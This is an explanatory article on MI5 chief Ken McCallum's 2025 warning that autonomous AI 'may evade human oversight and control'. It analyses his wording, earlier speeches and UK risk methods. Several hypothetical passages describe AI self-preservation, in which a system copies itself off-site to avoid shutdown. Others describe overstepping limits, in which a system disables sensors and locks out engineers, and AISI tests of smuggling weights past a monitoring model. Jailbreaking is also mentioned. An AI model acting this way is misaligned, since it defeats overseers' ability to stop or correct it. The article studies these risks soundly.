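# MI5 Director General Ken McCallum's 2025 warning about autonomous AI evading human control

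## What is MI5, and what is its annual threat update?

MI5 is the United Kingdom's domestic security service. On 16 October 2025 its Director General, Ken McCallum, gave his annual public speech about threats to the country. Most of it concerned terrorists and hostile governments. Towards the end he added that MI5, which usually investigates people, also had to prepare for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that may one day escape human control.

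### What MI5 does

MI5, formally called the Security Service, has existed since 1909 and has its headquarters at Thames House in Westminster. By law, it works under the authority of the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing and homeland security. MI5 divides its work into countering terrorism, countering state threats, and protective security.

Terrorism has taken up much of MI5's effort for a generation. According to MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update* (2024), the transcript of his October 2024 speech, MI5 and the police had stopped 43 late-stage attack plots since March 2017. About three quarters of the counter-terrorism work dealt with Islamist extremists and a quarter with the extreme right. Much of the work is sorting through the hundreds of fragmentary leads that arrive each month, most of which turn out to be misleading, exaggerated or just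 talk. MI5 cannot investigate them all, so pursuing one lead effectively means leaving another alone.

"State threats" is MI5's term for espionage, sabotage, interference and violence directed by foreign governments. Catching spies is the oldest part of MI5's work against these threats, but the people it catches now are often amateurs. After European governments expelled hundreds of Russian spies from embassies, the Russian services began recruiting strangers on social media and paying them in cryptocurrency. In his 2025 speech, McCallum gave the example of six Bulgarians who worked for Russia for the money and the thrill, and who received a combined fifty years in prison (MI5, 2025).

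MI5's protective security work is mostly advice. Its National Protective Security Authority shows businesses, universities and people in public office how to guard their buildings, staff, supply chains and research. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sets the UK's terrorism threat level, is also based at MI5's headquarters, Thames House.

People often confuse MI5 with MI6. According to MI5's *Resources and Links*, MI6 (formally the Secret Intelligence Service) obtains secret information and runs operations to support the government's foreign policy. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, works on communications and reports to the Foreign Secretary. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, helps organisations defend themselves against cyber attacks. MI6 generally works abroad and MI5 at home, although McCallum has spoken of MI5 officers meeting their agents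 "from Bristol to Belfast to Baghdad". An agent here is a person who secretly supplies information to an officer, not the software that AI companies call agents.

### Ken McCallum

McCallum took over MI5 in April 2020. The BBC's *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* (2020) introduced him as a youthful Glaswegian mathematician. The government's official biography, *Director General of the Security Service (MI5) Ken McCallum*, describes his more than 25 years as an MI5 officer. He spent the first ten on terrorism connected with Northern Ireland. He then held senior posts countering Islamist terrorism, and later led MI5's early work on cyber security, when he expanded its dealings with private companies. In 2012 he took charge of all counter-terrorism investigations before and during the London Olympics, and was afterwards seconded to the government's business department. HSToday,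 an American homeland security news site, reported in 2020 that he was Deputy Director General before becoming head of MI5.

"I am MI5 born and bred," McCallum said in 2025, and his remarks are good evidence of what MI5 is worried about and intends to do. He has some technical training and has managed cyber work, but he is not an AI researcher, so he depends on specialists to tell him what AI systems can do, as any minister or senior official would.

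### The threat update

A threat update is a public speech in which MI5's Director General describes the threats to the UK. Newspapers call it annual, and MI5 usually does too, but MI5's *Threats and Advice* says only that the updates come "from time to time".

The format has become consistent over the years. McCallum speaks to an invited audience, normally at Thames House, and MI5 then publishes the full text on its website. Security correspondents attend, and GB News' *Britain needs to 'defend itself robustly' against Chinese security threats* mentioned them at the 2025 speech. Journalists can ask questions, so news reports can contain remarks that are missing from the official text. For instance, Semafor's *MI5 warns UK intelligence agency ‘stretched’ by growing threats* (2024) quoted McCallum as saying that the service had "an uncomfortable life" choosing what to leave undone. Those words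 are not in the published speech, so he presumably used them in his answers. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) drew openly on both the speech and the questions.

McCallum has given six such addresses, if the briefing of 2020 counts as one:

- 14 October 2020. At his first media briefing in the post he described what the BBC headlined as a "nasty mix": hostile activity by Russia and China, and fast-growing right-wing terrorism. Terrorism was still the biggest threat.
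- 14 July 2021. State threats had begun to reach ordinary people. MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021) includes a count of more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites.
- 16 November 2022. Russia, China and Iran came first, nine months into the full-scale war in Ukraine. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022) he spoke of the service's biggest shifts in a generation.
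- 8 October 2024. Terrorism and state aggression were rising together, in the "most complex and interconnected threat environment" MI5 had seen. The number of state threat investigations had gone up by 48% in a year.
- 16 October 2025. MI5 was in "a new era", with near-record volumes of terrorism investigations and a state threat "of equal or even greater scale". This is the speech with the warning about autonomous AI.
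- 13 October 2026. A more contested era had replaced the stability of the years after the Cold War, with AI making many threats worse, as CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) summed it up. McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5.

MI5 gave no annual threat update in 2023. The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?* called the 2024 speech the first since 2022, though McCallum spoke publicly on other occasions in between.

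The successive speeches show MI5's work shifting towards state threats. In 2020 terrorism clearly took up more of that work than anything else. By 2026, according to The News International's *MI5 intelligence chief Ken McCallum issues stark warning over threats facing UK* (2026), the terrorism and state threats missions were comparable in size, and MI5 was spending more time on hostile states than it had during the Cold War. The 2026 speech also dwelt on what people outside MI5 could do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) highlighted its emphasis on resilience, meaning the ability of infrastructure, society and technology to withstand attack.

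In 2021, McCallum explained why MI5 gives public speeches. He said that the public deserves to know what shapes MI5's priorities, and that the threats increasingly affect everyone's life. He also wanted recruits, and thought more people would apply if they knew what the service was like. MI5 also reaches the public in other ways (that year he had done a question session on Instagram and a joint radio interview with a senior police officer), but it keeps its methods and most of its work secret, and a long prepared account from its head is rare.

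McCallum also often uses the speeches to argue for policies. In 2021 he called for a new law against foreign spying and attacked Facebook's plans for end-to-end encryption, which would stop the company from reading its users' messages even when served with a warrant. In 2022 he backed the National Security Bill, which Parliament passed the next year. This advocacy doesn't make the speeches wrong, but it is relevant to how listeners judge them. In the AI passage of his 2025 speech, he asked for no new powers or money.

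### The AI Security Institute

In that passage, McCallum also named GCHQ and the AI Security Institute (AISI) as bodies he expected to be thinking about the problem. AISI is a much younger and different kind of organisation.

The Conservative government launched the AI Security Institute (AISI) as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Labour government renamed it in February 2025 to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", according to the official explanation quoted by the House of Lords Library. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not the Home Office or the intelligence agencies.

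Its staff test the most advanced AI models before and after release, research ways to reduce the risks they find, and share the results with the government, allies and the companies that built the models. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security, and lists the NCSC, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the "national security community" among its partners. The institute therefore already had a channel to the security services.

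AISI is not a regulator, and its early access to new models has depended on developers' cooperation. The UK had no AI-specific legislation when the Lords Library prepared its briefing for a debate in January 2026. Ministers had said a year earlier that they intended to establish AISI in law.

### Misuse and loss of control

Two different worries run through everything that McCallum and the government have said about AI.

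Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. For example, a man planning an attack might ask a chatbot to work out when a building is least guarded. He intends the harm, and the chatbot only makes him better at carrying it out.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. An autonomous AI system pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Suppose a company uses such a system to maintain its software. A shutdown would prevent the system from finishing, so it copies itself to a computer outside the company, and the engineers cannot find the copy. The system's own behaviour causes the problem, even though nobody involved wanted to do harm.

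AISI tests for the two risks differently. To measure misuse, its researchers give a model a large set of criminal requests, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing, and grade whether it refuses or gives substantial help. For the other risk, they have built 50 tasks that test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one test, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI model noticing. A model could refuse every criminal request and still have the skills to complete these tasks.

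The Lords Library, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising an AI system because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because their competitors have already handed the work over to AI. In the active kind, the system undermines the people in charge of it, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended. Preventing misalignment in advanced systems is known as the alignment problem.

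The two worries can overlap. A criminal could deliberately build a system that nobody, including the criminal, can switch off, which would be both misuse and loss of control. AISI's description of its work on autonomous systems covers both "misuse of AI systems escalating out of control" and systems that act harmfully without meaningful oversight. Still, governments have found the distinction useful enough to include in international texts. In the Bletchley declaration of November 2023, the UK and the other countries at the summit warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

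The distinction matters to MI5 in practice. The service has spent more than a century learning how to find the kind of people behind a case of misuse, who have phones, bank accounts and perhaps accomplices. But there may be no suspect to find if an AI system escapes its operators' control by itself.

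## What did McCallum say about AI in October 2025?

McCallum turned to AI about three quarters of the way through the speech, after covering terrorism, Russia, Iran and China and telling businesses where to find protective security advice. Only remarks on MI5's difficulties in the courts and a closing tribute to its staff followed the AI passage.

The passage on AI takes up 293 of the roughly 2,750 words in MI5's full text of the speech, or about 11%. Of these, 150 lead up to and discuss AI systems that might escape human control. That is about one word in eighteen of the whole speech, so it was not the main subject. But McCallum devoted only about 180 words to Iran, even though MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in the previous year.

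### The passage from start to finish

He began by calling AI "one last risk I can't ignore", and reminded the audience that technology had featured in every threat he had described. He then covered misuse in 28 words. He said would-be terrorists already "try to harness" AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets, while states "exploit" it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. The slight difference in verbs suggests that he thought states were having more success.

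McCallum spent three times as many words on MI5's own use of AI, and gave two examples. One program searches images MI5 has collected and picks out the one with a gun in it. Another searches large volumes of messages between suspects for a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot. He called this use ethical and responsible and said it made MI5 more effective and efficient, but gave no figures. In both examples, the software finds something and an investigator can then decide what to do about it. Neither is the kind of autonomous AI system that the rest of the passage is about.

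McCallum turned to AI with a small play on words. He said MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating its "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", and now also had to look at "the next frontier", which he described as "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems". Such systems, he said, "may evade human oversight and control". The word "non-human" is redundant, since all AI systems are non-human, but it marks the shift from the spies and terrorists he had discussed for the previous half hour.

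McCallum then said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering. He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and was, on the whole, a "tech optimist" who saw AI bringing real benefits. He didn't name a film, but Holden (2025), who covered the speech for Reuters, mentioned *The Terminator*, in which an AI system becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity.

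McCallum then said that, as AI capabilities "continue to power ahead", the public would expect organisations like MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about what "Defending the Realm" might require in future. The phrase echoes MI5's Latin motto, *Regnum Defende*. He did not say which of the three was in charge or how they would divide the work. He ended by saying that AI may never "mean" us harm but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless, and added, "We're on the case."

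Those last four words are in the present tense, so some work was apparently under way. He didn't mention a team, budget or product, and the AI Threat Assessment Centre was still a year away.

### How far do the hedges go?

A speaker who promises to choose his words carefully invites people to read them that way.

McCallum described the risk as "potential", which let him raise the subject without asserting that the risk exists today. A risk is already a chance of harm, so a potential risk is, strictly, a chance of a chance of harm. But people often use the phrase loosely, and it would be a mistake to read McCallum's use of it as a calculation.

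"Future" is ambiguous because it describes the risks and not the systems. McCallum could have meant systems that nobody has built yet, or systems already in use that become dangerous as they improve or as people give them more to do.

By saying "may evade", McCallum claimed only that evasion is possible. The phrase would fit whether it happens to one system in a million or to most of them. It also covers both a loss of oversight, where people can no longer see what a system is doing, and a loss of control, where they can no longer stop it. An engineer might see a system misbehave but be unable to shut it down, or might have a working off switch but not know there was a reason to use it.

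McCallum committed MI5 only to "scope out" the risk, which means surveying it before deciding what to do. He promised nothing for AI like the work he described against Russia, which included disrupting plots, detecting people who take orders and tracing those who give them. He was also tentative about how AI would affect MI5's own work. He wanted people to think about what defending the country "might need to look like", which leaves open the possibility that it need not change much.

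McCallum hedged all his claims about the risk, but hardly any about the duty to study it. He said that MI5 "need[s]" to look at the risk in 2025, and that the thinking should happen "today". He also stated without qualification that AI capabilities continue to advance quickly. His argument depends on that fact, since a danger that might come with more capable systems would hardly be urgent if the systems had stopped improving.

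McCallum's Hollywood disclaimer is weaker than it may sound. He said he was not predicting the film scenarios, but he did not say they were impossible.

### The claim that remains

Without the reassurances, McCallum's claim is roughly that autonomous AI systems could at some point get beyond people's ability to watch or stop them, and that harm could follow whether or not anything intended it. He considers the possibility serious enough that Britain's security organisations should study it now.

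McCallum's position is modest, but anyone who thinks loss of control belongs only in fiction would reject it, as would anyone who thinks governments can wait for a first disaster before looking into the risk.

He left out a good deal that a listener might want to know:

- How likely loss of control is.
- When it might happen. The nearest he came to a date was "in the years ahead".
- Which systems or companies he had in mind. In the same speech he named Russia, Iran and China, and a Chinese hacking campaign, SALT TYPHOON.
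- Any incident. On terrorism he could report 19 late-stage plots disrupted since the start of 2020, and on state threats a 35% rise in the number of people under investigation. He offered no count of any kind for autonomous AI.
- How bad the harm could be. He used the word "harm" twice and never gave it a size.
- What AI companies should do. He pointed businesses to advice on sabotage, theft and drones, but asked nothing of the developers who build the systems.

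Secrecy may explain some of these gaps, and the passage is too short for much detail. McCallum may also not have known more than he said. The speech doesn't show whether MI5 had produced a classified assessment that included a probability.

### Comparison with the official probability scale

British intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary to state how likely something is, and McCallum has presumably been reading it for much of his career. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Intelligence* (2023), military analysts developed the first version in the early 2000s, and analysts across the UK's intelligence assessment community now use an updated version. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) maintains it and leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government. The post was established in 2005 within the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

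PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the scale, known as the probability yardstick, in seven bands:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

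The gaps between the bands are deliberate, because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. Analysts use words instead of percentages for a similar reason. Most of their judgements do not rest on numerical data, so "55%" would look more exact than it is. The yardstick ensures that a minister who reads "unlikely" has roughly the same probability in mind as the analyst who wrote it.

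Neither "may" nor "potential" is on the scale. PHIA warns analysts against this sort of wording, and gives the example "if X were to occur then Y might happen". Such a sentence sounds like a judgement, but nobody can tell what the judgement is. McCallum's remark about systems that "may evade" control has the same defect if it is read as an intelligence assessment. A listener who thought the chance was 2% and another who thought it was 90% could both quote him accurately.

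McCallum's "potential" works in the same way as "possible" does in an example from Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on intelligence estimates in the 1950s and 1960s. In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent imagined an analyst briefing others on whether a foreign country would lengthen the runways at an airfield. If the analyst calls it "possible", the audience learns only that it is neither certain nor impossible. To tell them more, the analyst has to say something bolder, like "probably".

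American analysts later gave "may" an official meaning. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) reprints the explanation of terms that accompanied a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. The analysts used "might" and "may" when they could not assess the likelihood of an event, usually because information was missing or fragmentary. They used phrases such as "we cannot dismiss" for unlikely or remote events whose consequences were serious enough to mention.

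McCallum's passage has elements of both. His "may" would suit a risk whose likelihood nobody can yet estimate, and a House of Lords Library briefing a few weeks later did describe the likelihood of loss of control as uncertain. His "can't ignore" is closer to "cannot dismiss". But he was a British official giving a speech, and there is no sign that he had the American definitions in mind, so it would be a mistake to read "can't ignore" as "below 50%".

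The government had already used the yardstick for AI before the speech. In May 2025, five months earlier, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* used it for forecasts, most of them with a date. The report rated fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027", which corresponds to a probability of about 25% to 35%. It judged there was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. Readers can check such forecasts against events, but nothing that happens or fails to happen by any particular date would show that McCallum was wrong.

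Under PHIA's (2025) common standards for analysts, a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, and analysts who use probability words that aren't on the PHIA yardstick should explain what they mean by them. McCallum gave something like a hypothesis and a very vague timeframe, but no probability from the yardstick.

He broke no rule, because the standards apply to written assessments, not speeches. He did not use the yardstick's terms elsewhere in the speech either, but the rest mostly described things that had already happened, such as arrests, plots and convictions, which needed no probability. The absence matters more in the one passage about something that had not happened, because nobody can cite the speech as evidence that MI5 considers loss of control either likely or unlikely.

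Analysts also give a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence in the probability, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst might judge an event unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement and expect to revise the figure next month. Autonomous AI is new and changing quickly, so any probability MI5 gave for it in 2025 would presumably have had a low confidence rating.

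### Why would it be "reckless to ignore" the risk?

McCallum justified the work without giving a probability, arguing that a responsible organisation that is unsure of the risk would be reckless to do nothing. Earlier in the speech he had used the same word for people who take on work for Iran. A reckless person knows about a danger and carries on regardless, so calling inaction reckless implies that the warning signs are already good enough to act on, even if nobody can say how likely the harm is.

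The reasoning behind this is the same as for buying insurance. Few people expect their house to burn down this year, and they insure it anyway, because the loss would be large and the premium is small. For a government, the comparison has four parts: the probability of the harm (*p*), its cost (*L*), the share of that cost that preparation would avert (*r*), and the price of preparing (*C*). Preparation is worth paying for when

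*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of the real risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance in the next ten years that an AI system escapes control and does £50 billion of damage. A small team studying the problem would cost £10 million over that time and would reduce the damage by a tenth. The expected saving is 1% of a tenth of £50 billion, or £50 million. That is five times the cost of the team, even though there is a 99% chance that it will prepare for something that never happens.

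With these figures, the team pays for itself at any probability above 0.2%, so an expert who put the chance at 1% and another who put it at 20% should both fund it. In such a case, an official can reasonably decide to prepare without first settling the probability.

However, the result depends heavily on whether preparation works. If the team could avert only a hundredth of the damage, the expected saving would fall to £5 million, and the money would be better spent on other MI5 work, since the service cannot investigate every terrorism lead it receives. McCallum did not claim to know how to reduce the risk, which leaves a serious gap in the argument if it is read as a case for large-scale preparation.

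A more general objection is that this reasoning can justify preparing for anything, because the probability hardly matters if the imagined harm is large enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an alien invasion in the next ten years is one in ten million, and that someone values the loss of humanity at £5,000 trillion. If a defence team could avert a tenth of that loss, the expected saving would be £50 million, exactly as in the AI example. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger can demand your wallet by promising an astronomical reward, as long as you admit a tiny chance that he is telling the truth. McCallum's wording is open to this objection because he gave neither a probability nor a size for the harm.

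A good reply starts with a minimum standard of evidence, so that a risk doesn't qualify on the size of the harm alone. The British government already has such a standard for its National Security Risk Assessment, the internal list of the most serious risks to the country. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a version of the rules, which required a credible possibility that the event would occur within two years. In general, that meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or credible evidence in place of that figure. The alien invasion easily fails this test, while the hypothetical AI risk passes because 1% over ten years is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year.

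Whether the real risk passes depends on the evidence about what AI systems can do, which McCallum did not discuss. If "the years ahead" meant more than two years, the two-year limit might also have excluded the risk in 2025.

The strongest reply is that McCallum asked for thinking about the risk, not for a place on the list. Studying a doubtful risk takes fewer resources than defending against it, and helps to show whether the risk is real. If MI5 looked hard at autonomous AI for two years and found little to worry about, it could stop, having lost some staff time. PHIA similarly expects ordinary analysts to evaluate competing hypotheses systematically when an improbable outcome would have a high impact.

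The argument justifies what McCallum proposed, but not much more. Using the same sentence to justify a ban on certain AI systems or a large new agency would require the numbers he left out, because those measures would cost far more.

### Harm without intent

McCallum said, "Artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm." MI5's text puts "mean" in quotation marks. LBC's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) carries the Press Association's version, which reads "'mean' to cause us harm", perhaps because he departed slightly from his script. He seems to have doubted whether the word applies to a machine at all, and he made his argument so that it didn't depend on the answer.

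This is an unusual thing for the head of MI5 to say, because security services normally treat intent as part of what makes a threat. A chemistry teacher may know how to make a bomb, but MI5 has no reason to investigate one who doesn't want to. ProtectUK, the police's counter-terrorism advice service, lists terrorists' intentions among the factors behind the national threat level, along with their capabilities, the available intelligence and the timescale.

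An AI system's capability could be enough to make it a threat, even without ill will. Suppose a company tells an AI system to reduce the number of security alerts on its network. The system finds that the quickest way is to switch off the sensors, and then blocks engineers from turning them back on because that would bring back the alerts. The House of Lords Library calls this kind of error goal misspecification, in which developers set an objective and the system, in pursuing it, ends up with aims they never intended.

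McCallum's warning does not depend on machines having desires, so the common reply that they have none, and so cannot turn against people, does not answer it. The company with the dead sensors would be no better off if that reply were true. A sceptic would have to argue, for example, about whether AI systems will become capable enough to evade control, or whether people will monitor them well enough. The remark also counts against the more lurid accounts, since the danger he described does not require a machine that hates humanity. Still, he said "may never" and not "will never", so he did not rule out that an AI system could one day have hostile aims of its own.

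The absence of malicious intent makes the risk harder to assess with the government's existing methods. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* divides risks into malicious and non-malicious ones. For a malicious risk such as a terrorist attack, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability, look two years ahead and score the result with the probability yardstick. For a non-malicious risk such as a severe storm, they look five years ahead and rely on extensive data, modelling and expert analysis. An AI system that escapes control by accident fits the non-malicious category, because there is no attacker whose intent officials could weigh. But officials lack the long record of past cases that they have for storms, and unlike a storm, an AI system might try to get around the defences against it.

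## What had he said about AI in 2023 and 2024?

McCallum had spoken about AI in public at least twice before the warning. At a summit in California in October 2023, he treated it as something that terrorists and hostile states could use or steal. In his October 2024 threat update, he mentioned it once, as a tool that MI5 uses. He did not raise the possibility of AI systems escaping human control on either occasion, though the prime minister had done so in public by then.

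### The Stanford summit, October 2023

On 17 October 2023 McCallum shared a stage at Stanford University with FBI director Christopher Wray and the heads of the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand security services. Their countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, and the five men had never appeared together in public before. Former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice interviewed them at the Hoover Institution, the Stanford think tank that hosted the event with the FBI.

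The Stanford event took place two weeks before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, but the security chiefs had come to Silicon Valley to accuse China of stealing technology. Hamas had attacked Israel ten days before the event, and in the BBC's *MI5 fears Israel-Gaza war could fuel radicalisation* (2023) McCallum talked mostly about whether the war would push people in Britain towards violence.

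In part, he treated AI as valuable property to be protected from theft, saying that states leading in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would "have the power to shape all our futures". LBC's *MI5 warns of sharp rise in foreign states trying to steal secrets* (2023) describes how a start-up can permanently lose its intellectual property abroad without being hacked, by taking money from an investor it knows little about and signing a contract. Smith's Harlow, a British engineering firm, went into administration in 2020 after its Chinese partner obtained vital technology from it and then dropped the deal. MI5's investigations into Chinese activity increased sevenfold between 2018 and 2022.

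McCallum proposed advice as the remedy. He said MI5 had surveyed universities that received its guidance on protecting research, and 84% of them had changed how they made decisions (Hoover Institution transcript, 2023). He didn't want universities to close themselves off. His example of a risk to avoid was a PhD student in advanced robotics whose sponsor was the Chinese army.

Rice also asked the panel which technologies adversaries wanted and how they might use them. McCallum was reluctant to go into detail because he did not want to "give good ideas to bad people". But he said AI would give both sophisticated and unsophisticated adversaries "new access to dangerous knowledge", and that this could happen "sooner than we might think".

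Counter Terror Business' *MI5 chief warns of emerging AI threat at Five Eyes Summit* quotes his comments at the summit on deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images of real people. He thought they could cause "confusion and dissension and chaos", and that people other than hostile states' intelligence officers might also use them to sway public opinion. He added that AI risked "enabling terrorism".

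Wray gave the more concrete examples, saying people had already used AI to look for bomb-making instructions and to spread terrorist propaganda. According to The Hill's *FBI's Wray says AI has been used to amplify 'terrorist propaganda'*, McCallum warned that groups might "jailbreak" AI models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safety rules. Jailbreaking belongs under misuse because a person deliberately gets the model to answer, though it is also a failure of control in one sense, since the developer trained the model to refuse.

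Fox News reported that he also called AI "one of those issues where no one has a monopoly of wisdom". Companies knew far more about it than MI5 did, and he wanted governments to work on it with them and, "crucially", with each other. However, the partnership he had in mind was against people who would misuse or steal the technology.

McCallum balanced this with an example of AI helping MI5. MI5's hidden microphones record thousands of hours of audio. AI can translate the recordings into a language that analysts work in and pick out passages that may be clues. He was careful to say that this use of AI was not cutting-edge.

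Nobody on the stage discussed AI acting by itself. Wray came closest when he listed "autonomy" among the technologies that adversaries wanted to acquire.

### The October 2024 threat update

A year later, McCallum's threat update had a single sentence about AI, in which he said MI5 used it "lawfully and ethically" to find threats in "an avalanche of information". The full text MI5 published doesn't mention risk from AI itself, or terrorists or states misusing AI. The second omission is more surprising after his remarks at Stanford.

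The sentence came at the end of his remarks on China. He had just urged people working on cutting-edge technology in business and universities to read official guidance on protecting their work. He then said that MI5 uses the country's technological edge as well as protecting it, and gave AI as the first example, followed by cloud computing and techniques that let MI5 and private companies combine data without either side revealing more than it needs to. AI was presumably part of the technology he wanted to protect, but he did not name it as a target of theft.

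The speech gave McCallum plenty of openings to warn about AI. It covered online radicalisation, disinformation, encryption and Russian hacking, as well as a man from Coventry who had designed a 3D-printed armed drone for Islamic State. McCallum described the internet as central to today's threats but did not add that AI was making them worse, a point he made in two sentences in 2025.

McCallum's public concern about AI rose and fell from year to year. His MI5 threat update of November 2022 did not name AI. The closest it came was a reference to working with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on better ways to analyse data. He said a good deal about AI at Stanford in 2023, almost nothing in 2024, and much more in 2025.

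### What was new in 2025?

The table compares what he said about AI on the three occasions.

| | Stanford, October 2023 | Threat update, October 2024 | Threat update, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Terrorists, hostile states and others who misuse or steal AI | None connected with AI | Terrorists and states that misuse AI, and possibly autonomous AI systems themselves |
| Role of AI | Tool for adversaries and for MI5; target of theft | Tool for MI5 | Tool for adversaries and for MI5; possible actor |
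| Certainty | Misuse is mostly a future danger, "potentially sooner than we might think" | MI5's own use is a plain fact | Misuse is already happening; systems "may" evade control |
| Partners named | Five Eyes services, companies and universities | None for AI itself; the NCSC and private companies nearby | GCHQ, MI6 and the AI Security Institute |

The clearest change in 2025 was that McCallum described AI itself as a possible source of danger. In his earlier statements, a person was always behind the harm, such as a terrorist seeking instructions or a spy seeking a trade secret.

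His language on misuse had also become firmer. In 2023 he had said what AI "will give" to adversaries and what deepfakes might make possible. In the 2025 MI5 text, he said terrorists "already try" to use AI and states "exploit" it. In October 2023, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* had made a similar forecast, saying that AI had the potential to help terrorists with propaganda, weapons development and attack planning, among other things. McCallum's 2025 list of terrorist uses is close to that one, but he was reporting attempts rather than forecasting them, and neither list shows how often terrorists succeed.

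Most of his other 2025 remarks on AI resembled earlier ones. Each time, he had praised MI5's own use of AI and called it ethical. His "tech optimist" remark in 2025 was similar to one he made at Stanford, where he said new technologies brought "real opportunities as well as risks".

The partners he named also changed, though less obviously. In Silicon Valley he had asked for help from companies and other governments. In the AI passage of 2025 he named only parts of the British state, even though private companies build the systems he was worried about. The government had not yet announced the AI Security Institute when he spoke at Stanford, but the institute was almost a year old by his October 2024 speech, which did not mention it.

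This shows only that the warning was new compared with these speeches and the remarks reported from Stanford. McCallum has also spoken elsewhere, including in the annual Bowman lecture at the University of Glasgow, and he may have discussed the subject privately long before he did so in public.

### Why did he raise it in 2025 and not before?

The idea was not new to the British government. Nine days after the Stanford event, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech at the Royal Society to prepare for the Bletchley summit (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told people not to lose sleep over it and noted that some experts thought it would never happen, but argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because the consequences would be so serious.

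McCallum's argument two years later had much the same structure as Sunak's. Both men raised the danger, said they did not want to frighten anyone, and concluded that it would be irresponsible to do nothing. Sunak's version was more dramatic because he connected loss of control with "super intelligence" and quoted a statement by AI experts about the risk of human extinction. He was also more definite about the odds, calling the risk unlikely, while McCallum gave no likelihood. Little in McCallum's warning would have shocked anyone who had listened to Sunak, except that it came from the head of MI5.

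The papers that the government published with Sunak's speech help to explain why that was a surprise. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes one as a discussion paper on advanced AI that covered societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and another as an assessment of risks to 2025 that drew partly on intelligence. The assessment was mainly about what people might do with AI. It said that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks by 2025 than to create wholly new ones. It predicted some surprises, including from the unpredictability of AI systems, but did not discuss systems that escape control.

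They also defined a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". Under that definition, an AI system that slips out of control by accident is a risk but not a threat. McCallum's 2025 wording is consistent with this, since he spoke of "today's threats" from people and "potential future risks" from autonomous AI. He may have been avoiding repetition, but the distinction is natural for a security official.

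In 2023, loss of control was already on the government's agenda, but its intelligence-based paper focused on human adversaries, as McCallum did at Stanford. In 2025 he addressed the two subjects together. There are three plausible reasons for the change, and they are hard to separate.

The occasion explains much of his silence at Stanford about AI evading human control. The event was about protecting innovation from China, and Rice asked him about adversaries. He began his answer "when it comes to AI use by our adversaries", so it would be unfair to treat it as a complete account of his views on AI. His silence is only weak evidence that MI5 had dismissed the risk.

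The occasion explains the difference between the 2024 and 2025 speeches less well. Both were threat updates, and McCallum could choose what to include. He gave the 2024 speech at the Counter Terrorism Operations Centre, which made terrorism more prominent, and he complained that MI5 was badly stretched. But he had at least as many terrorists and spies to talk about in 2025, and he still discussed autonomous AI.

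McCallum came closest to explaining the 2025 warning himself when he said that AI capabilities "continue to power ahead". In October 2023 most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered one message at a time. By October 2025 companies were selling AI agents that could browse the web, or write and run software, with little supervision. A system that can run programs on other computers has more ways to evade people than one that only answers questions, so the warning probably sounded less far-fetched than it would have two years earlier.

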